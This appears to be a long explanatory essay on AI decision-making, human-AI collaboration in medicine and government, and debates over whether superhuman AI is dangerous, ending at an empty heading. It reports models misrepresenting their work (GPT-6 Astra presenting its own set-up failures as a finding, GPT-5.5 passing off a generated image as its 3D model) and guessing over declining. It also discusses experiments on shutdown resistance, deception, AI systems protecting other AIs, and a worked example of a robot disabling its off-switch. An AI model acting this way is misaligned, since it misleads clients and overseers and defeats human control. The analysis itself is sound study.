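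In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen Zhi, one of the researchers, says that GPT-4 would also calculate the right order and then change it to manage a risk that didn't exist. This is a failure of decision-making, since the model had already solved the problem. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and newer models may not share this fault. Chen says his team has found biases in newer models too, sometimes with different causes, but the article gives no figures.

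*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives some idea of what newer systems do. In one case, a standard algorithm recommended ordering no more of an H&M top because it counted 936 units as on their way. A system that combined the algorithm with Gemini identified some of these orders as lost, put the effective stock at 390, and ordered 210. In another case, Gemini chased demand, as the older models had. After sales rose from around 100 per period to 122, 121 and 145, it treated the increase as lasting and forecast 145–150 for the next period.

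A model can also write a rule for making the decisions. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines one that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol designed for a harder problem, in which deliveries take time and customers who find an empty shelf don't come back for the item. ("OR" stands for operations research.) The rule projects how much stock will be left when the new order arrives and orders enough to reach a target, up to a maximum:

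order = target − projected stock − γ × uncertainty.

Researchers had already studied this method with γ set to zero. With a negative γ, the shop orders more when its future stock is harder to predict. If the target is 200, the projected stock is 120, the uncertainty is 30 units and γ is −0.5, the shop orders 95 units instead of 80.

Such a rule is consistent, like the formulas that outperformed clinicians, so it won't start responding to imaginary risks halfway through the year. But the H&M example resembles Meehl's broken leg, because a fixed rule can't detect that an expected shipment has disappeared.

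### From theorems to office work

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can guarantee even slightly better results than the standard approximations, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, when dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, a method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof gives computer scientists reason to stop looking for an efficient method with a better guarantee. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

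That same month, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The graders used the standards they apply to employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

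The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. It didn't check whether its own set-up could explain the result.

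Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the staff standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

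OpenAI's proof and Epoch's tests involved different systems, but the same contrast can occur within a single system. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and cites Ethan Mollick's description of the model as "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with very uneven abilities. A model's abilities can also differ between technical subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

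The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often an AI system's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) later reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

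Better models explain only part of this rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave the systems professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it was good enough. The index also measures a mix of decision-making and workmanship. A system can choose a sensible layout for a bathroom and still fail because it can't operate the design software. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. This was a bad decision as well as bad workmanship, because a client who opened the model file would have seen that the picture didn't match it.

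### Whether to answer

A model that may not know a fact has to decide whether to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −*L*, and saying "I don't know" is worth 0. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

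The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

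A high rate doesn't always mean bad decisions. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of wrong and declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Model B | 120 | 80 | 800 | 9% |

Model A is right nine times out of ten when it answers, and model B six times out of ten. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, A's 810 right and 90 wrong answers are worth 810 − 4 × 90 = 450, while B's 120 right and 80 wrong answers are worth 120 − 4 × 80 = −200. Model A has the higher rate even though it makes much better decisions about when to answer. Readers need to consider the rate together with the number of right answers and the harm a mistake does, which is much greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

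Still, the low rates show that a leading model doesn't have to guess so often. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second the next month with a rate more than five times as high. The developer's choice of training probably matters a great deal. If a training exercise gives no marks for a blank or a wrong answer, guessing never scores worse than declining, and a model that learns to maximise its marks will guess.

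### Separate abilities or uneven training

One explanation for these results is that solving problems and deciding what to do are separate abilities, and that AI developers have made much more progress on the first. GPT-4's orders seem to fit this, because the model found the right answer and then did something else. GPT-6 Astra's experiment also seems to fit, because it required the model to notice a problem that nobody had given it.

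Another explanation is that decisions in open-ended work are harder to score, so it is harder to train a system to make them well. Writing a proof also involves decisions, such as which approach to try and when to give up on it. But a bad choice wastes only computing time, because a proof-checking program can reject any argument with a gap. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is sound. With a perfect checker, a system that makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding a proof. If the checker mistakenly accepts 1% of the bad attempts, it will pass about 30 of them along with three good ones, so only about one accepted attempt in eleven is right. Without a checker, the system has to pick an attempt itself, and a random pick would be right one time in 1,000.

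Nothing as reliable as a proof checker exists for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results for older models agreed with those of human judges. It accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. A developer who trained a model to satisfy this judge would have rewarded bad work more often than good. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

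The scoring explanation fits more of the evidence. If deciding were a separate ability that AI lacked, the models should also have done badly at choosing between gambles and at forecasting. They do well at both, and both have clear scores. Ge and colleagues found that mathematical training improved choices between gambles. The scoring explanation also accounts for why models did better at Epoch's coding tasks than at its design tasks. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in about a year is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier between solving problems and making decisions.

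But scores on open-ended work don't rise with every new model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, and so did GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An explanation based on scoring also doesn't easily account for the models' failure to improve at *Earthborne Rangers*, because players can see how they are doing during the game. Learning from a long, complicated experience may be a separate weakness. People in open-ended jobs use this kind of learning to develop a sense of which questions are worth asking.

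A stronger test would be to train models on thousands of expert-graded research plans, then ask them to plan studies in an unfamiliar field. If the main obstacle is that plans are hard to score, the models should improve about as much as models do at mathematics with similar amounts of reliable feedback. If they improved only on plans like those in the training set, that would suggest choosing what matters requires more than reliable feedback.

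Neither explanation refutes the definition of intelligence as decision-making. By that definition, a system that can prove a famous conjecture but can't tell a faulty experiment from a discovery is less intelligent than its proofs suggest, much as Deep Blue was less intelligent than its chess suggested. The results do undermine a common inference in arguments about displacement, that a system that succeeds at very hard problems could also run a laboratory or a company.

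Scores like Epoch's also don't translate directly into the share of work that machines could take over. A client who has to find and fix the faults in a piece of work may save little by having a machine do most of it, so a rise from 65% to 82% may change less than a later rise from 95% to 100%. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch's staff now partly automate one task, basic chart-making, and that Epoch removed it from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

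## What happens when people decide with machines or hand decisions over

A machine that decides better than people changes little until someone follows its advice or lets it act. The displacement argument assumes people will do one or the other wherever competence matters. Experiments can test part of that assumption by measuring whether a person's involvement improves the result and whether people can tell good advice from bad. Governments, clinics and individuals have also handed real decisions to machines, sometimes with no evidence that the machines decided well.

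### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

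| | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 analysis | +0.53 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But on average, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two working alone.

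The two analyses used almost entirely different studies, so their agreement is good evidence of a real pattern. But only 171 of the newer one's results include a test of the AI alone. AI agents also found its papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses slightly understate how well the combination does compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, because researchers pick the better one after seeing both scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is partly due to luck.

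In the 2024 analysis, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations over the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design for both:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

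A person with an AI adviser has to decide whom to believe when the two disagree. Suppose the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and the final answer is wrong if both are wrong. With the hotel reviews, exactly one of them would be right in 48% of cases. People scored 69% overall, so they must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people must have sided with the right one in about 86% of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61%. People who knew about birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, but people who couldn't spot fake reviews apparently couldn't tell when the AI had misjudged one.

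The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, although the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

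These results give an employer who cares only about accuracy a reason to remove the person once the AI is clearly better. That supports the displacement argument, as long as the employer can find out which is better before choosing.

### Doctors with and without AI

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care doctors to write plans for 200 invented patients. After the doctors saw advice from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had the chance to revise their plans, the share that matched clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On a larger set of similar cases, a newer Gemini model working alone reached 84.6%.

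The researchers, nearly all from Google, warn against concluding that the AI beat the doctors. The scoring favours long, complete answers, and an AI can easily list every possible test, whereas doctors usually write down only the most useful next steps. The study had no comparison group of doctors who revised their plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 62.3% of the time without AI and 74.6% with it. Consultations with AI took about 11% longer. Doctors working without AI couldn't use reference works as they normally would, and one researcher works for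 the company that makes the tool.

Three other trials also tested the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which an AI system compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors complex cases to work through with or without GPT-4.

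| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Diagnostic cases, custom GPT (2026) | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Complex general cases, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The trials used different scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Doctors with AI scored below the AI alone in every row, though the difference in the second row could be due to chance.

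In the kidney trial, doctors committed to an answer before seeing GPT-5's. In 178 cases the doctors were wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected themselves in 85 of them. More accurate advice wouldn't have helped in the other 93, because the advice was already right.

Written cases probably overstate AI's ability, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat human clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes AMIE, an AI system used in a real clinic. AMIE's diagnoses and plans were about as good overall as the doctors', but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

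*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a large randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. In it, 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, saw 9,691 patients with or without AI advice. Reviewers judged the notes and treatment plans better when clinicians had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but their data were also compatible with no effect.

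OpenAI reported earlier that clinicians using the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Both results could be right. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the AI, so most errors may not have affected what happened in the next two weeks.

### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Psychologists call reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion". In one experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. They could earn money for accurate predictions, and chose in advance whether to be paid for their own predictions or a statistical model's. The model was off by an average of 22 percentile points and people by 27, so choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38.

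Before choosing, some participants saw how the model had done on 15 other students. This made them less likely to bet on it, even if they had also made their own predictions and done worse than the model. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly.

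Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's.

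The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that even in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than not. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, which most of us discount. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. It disappeared among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

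Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in some of ChatGPT's advice. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

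In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, when the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis. So did 38.8% of the doctors who couldn't see it, because some cases mislead both people and machines. Counting how often doctors agreed with bad advice would therefore have greatly exaggerated the AI's influence. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of that influence, though with this number of consultations it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

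In the kidney trial, by contrast, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw bad advice. This is only limited reassurance, because GPT-5's advice was probably right for many of the 69. Still, committing to an answer first may help protect against bad advice, since the doctor can then compare their own diagnosis with the machine's.

Aversion is therefore most likely when people have seen the machine make mistakes and trust their own judgement, as experts often do. Appreciation is more likely when they haven't seen its mistakes and the alternative is a stranger's opinion. Automation bias is a particular risk when the advice sounds plausible, arrives before people have made up their minds and takes effort to check.

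The same profession can make both kinds of mistake. In the Kenyan clinics, the AI showed a red alert when it classified a clinician's decision as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28.4% of the time.

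### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government handed over a large number of decisions to a system that made them badly. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was meant to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It compared two databases and did some arithmetic, without using AI.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office recorded what employers had paid people over longer periods, often a whole year. If the tax records showed more income than someone had reported to the benefits agency, the system asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, it spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

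Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaged over the year, the student's income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$450.

| | Actual income while on benefits | Averaged income |
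|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit at that income | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The student receives a demand for A$5,850 despite owing nothing. Although the arithmetic is correct, the rule is wrong for anyone whose income varies, as it does for many people who need benefits for only part of a year.

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme, and ministers approved it in 2015, expecting it to save more than a billion dollars. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme, the proposal that went to the Cabinet didn't mention this problem.

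Before Robodebt, staff sometimes used averages, but they also asked employers for payroll records. Robodebt relied on recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. This made each review much cheaper for the department, which went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week.

Several people outside the department could have stopped it. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in individual cases, but neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice. In 2018, an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services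 in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but Social Services never had the opinion finalised.

The scheme stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of this.

The government adopted Robodebt because it was expected to save money, not because the system made good decisions. The people who received evidence of its errors had reasons not to act on it. A false debt caused the department little trouble unless the recipient appealed, and recipients who paid without appealing made the scheme look successful.

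The scheme failed mainly because of incentives, which a more intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily have corrected. Such a machine might have detected that averages are a poor guide to fortnightly income, but some officials already knew this.

### Officials and risk scores

Governments often respond to such failures by letting an official overrule the machine. How much this helps depends on when officials use that power. In the bail research described earlier, most judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have.

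In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the requirement only slightly increased the number of people released, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. A good score can therefore have little effect even when the law requires officials to consider it.

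From 2014, a computer in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The system may have been very accurate, or clerks may have had no time to question it or feared having to justify a change.

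A technical fault in Pennsylvania provided a better test, and it showed that people can be a useful check on a machine when they have information it lacks. Staff on Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software displayed some scores incorrectly. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them.

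### What people ask chatbots to decide

People consult chatbots about their private lives by choice, so these conversations show which decisions they hand over voluntarily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each risk. For value judgements, a severe case might be a user who says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

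Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development.

Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. These rates may be too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

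The ratings are uncertain. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. The researchers also saw only single conversations and had to guess what each user valued. Asking for help with a difficult message isn't necessarily a loss of control, since people have long asked their friends for the same help.

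Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Among conversations with user feedback, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possible reason is that the kind of people who give feedback changed. If developers train a model on such approval, they may teach it to take over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves.

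These users can't have been relying on measured decision quality, because no benchmark tests decisions such as whether to leave a partner or forgive a brother. They may have wanted reassurance, or an answer in the middle of the night.

### Quality, cost and convenience

People's stated preferences are more cautious. In a 2025 study described by Cambridge Judge Business School, Micha Kaiser, Cass Sunstein and Lucia Reisch asked people in six countries whether they preferred a human or an algorithm for ten decisions, including promotions, layoffs, health and family holidays. For the holiday, they chose between a travel agent with 30 years' experience and an algorithm with data on thousands of travellers. Majorities generally preferred the human. A brief explanation of how algorithms work made only a modest difference, and older people were especially hard to persuade.

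Such preferences may have little effect on whether people or machines decide. Australians on benefits didn't choose Robodebt, and employees who would rather have a human decide on their promotion usually can't insist on it. People also use chatbots for decisions that they might say in a survey should be left to humans, because a chatbot is free and available and a good human adviser may not be.

On this evidence, people delegate decisions for cost, speed and convenience at least as much as for measured decision quality. This isn't always irrational. The AI in the Kenyan clinics cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, as the researchers' best estimate suggests, preventing each failure costs $8, excluding the cost of running the software. A clinic could reasonably use it before anyone has proved that it works, provided that the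 risk of harm is low and clinicians can reject its advice. In Robodebt, the department got the savings but the errors harmed other people, so low cost was a much worse reason to delegate.

Quality has more influence on what an organisation delegates when the organisation bears the consequences of its own mistakes and checks the work. For example, Epoch AI has partly automated basic chart-making, which a model can now usually do acceptably. The second step of the displacement argument describes this kind of delegation well. But people can also hand over decisions that machines make badly, as in Australia, or keep decisions that a machine would make better, as in Kentucky's courts.

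## Whether the definition makes superhuman AI dangerous

Robodebt did harm because the system decided badly, whereas Russell worries about machines that decide well but pursue the wrong objective. Critics doubt his case that superhuman AI would be dangerous. Some think it uses "intelligence" in two senses, and others think it builds the danger into the definition of intelligence.

### What the objective leaves out

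Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a mathematical reason to expect harm. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values, which may be harmful if people care about one of them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

For example, suppose a delivery company has a budget of 100 to divide between speed and safety, and its planning system scores plans on speed alone. If each unit spent on speed adds a point, the highest-scoring plan spends all 100 on speed and nothing on safety. The scoring doesn't penalize safety, but any money spent on safety is no longer available for speed.

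Suppose the real benefit to people is *x* − *x*²/80, where *x* is spending on speed and *x*²/80 is the harm from accidents. The best plan for people spends 40 on speed and 60 on safety, for a benefit of 20. Spending everything on speed gives 100 − 125 = −25. A weak optimiser might compare a few random plans and choose the fastest, while a stronger one would do the same with many more plans.

| Random plans compared | Average spending on speed | Average spending on safety | Average benefit to people |
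|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 8 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | −12 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | −24 |

If the company scored plans on the full benefit instead, comparing 99 plans rather than one would raise the average benefit from 8 to almost 20. In this example, whether better decision-making helps or harms people depends on the company's objective.

The harm occurs because speed and safety are funded from the same budget. If safety had its own budget, the system would gain nothing by cutting it. A rule that safety must get at least 60 would also work, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand. That is easy for a delivery company and much harder for a system that affects most of what people care about.

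### Staying switched on

In the same piece, Russell argued that any sufficiently capable system would act to keep itself running and gain resources, because both would help with its task. The delivery system can't raise its score after someone switches it off, and a second computer would let it compare more plans. This reasoning applies to almost any task, so nobody would have to program a system to preserve itself.

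The argument applies only if the system's objective depends on what happens after someone might switch it off. The system must also be able to foresee being switched off and prevent it without losing more than it gains. Despite its skill, the chess program Stockfish has no information about the computer it runs on, so it can't protect that computer.

The system also has to be sure of its objective. Russell's remedy is therefore to build machines that pursue people's objectives but are uncertain what those are. Suppose a household robot has a plan with a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which value is correct and can switch the robot off.

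| | Good plan (70%) | Bad plan (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Let the owner decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the owner has information the robot lacks. This remains true as long as the owner misjudges plans less than 30% of the time. But a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would do better to disable the switch even if the owner was wrong only 5% of the time. The remedy therefore weakens as a machine becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

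Russell also notes that a machine learning what people want from their behavior has to allow for their mistakes, or it will conclude that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. He adds that the machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown, along with growing evidence of deception. But such behaviour may have a different cause from the one Russell described. Language models learn from text by people, who generally want to stay alive, so a model might imitate that wish without working out that survival would help with its task. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't seem a rational way to achieve a user's goal.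 If so, this danger comes from the training data and could exist in a system that makes poor decisions.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a more intelligent delivery system would not necessarily realise that accidents matter.

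Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument for danger like this:

1. Developers may realistically build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and nobody would be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

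The two philosophers accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, raised to a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given goals. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

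They then try each meaning in both premises. If intelligence is general, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. If intelligence is only instrumental, the claim about control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but threatened no one, because it dealt with nothing outside the game.

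Stories about dangerous machines usually give them wider abilities. In one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a computer told to maximise its chess performance realises that it needs more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon point out that it has to look beyond the chessboard to realise this, and they ask why it would never also consider whether winning at chess is worth so much. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

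### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that reflection would often change it.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and its only one is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

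Häggström allows that the machine might change its goal in some cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It might also promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine agrees. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

He also answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary. A superintelligent Go player could consider any moral claim a person can. It could correctly conclude that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still have no reason to care. It takes the possibility of being turned off into account because that affects how many games it will win.

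Häggström concedes that this reply could fail, but only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each part a 50% chance, assuming the parts before it were true, would give all three together a 12.5% chance.

Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a case in which the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it might turn human bodies into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

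### Whether one meaning is enough

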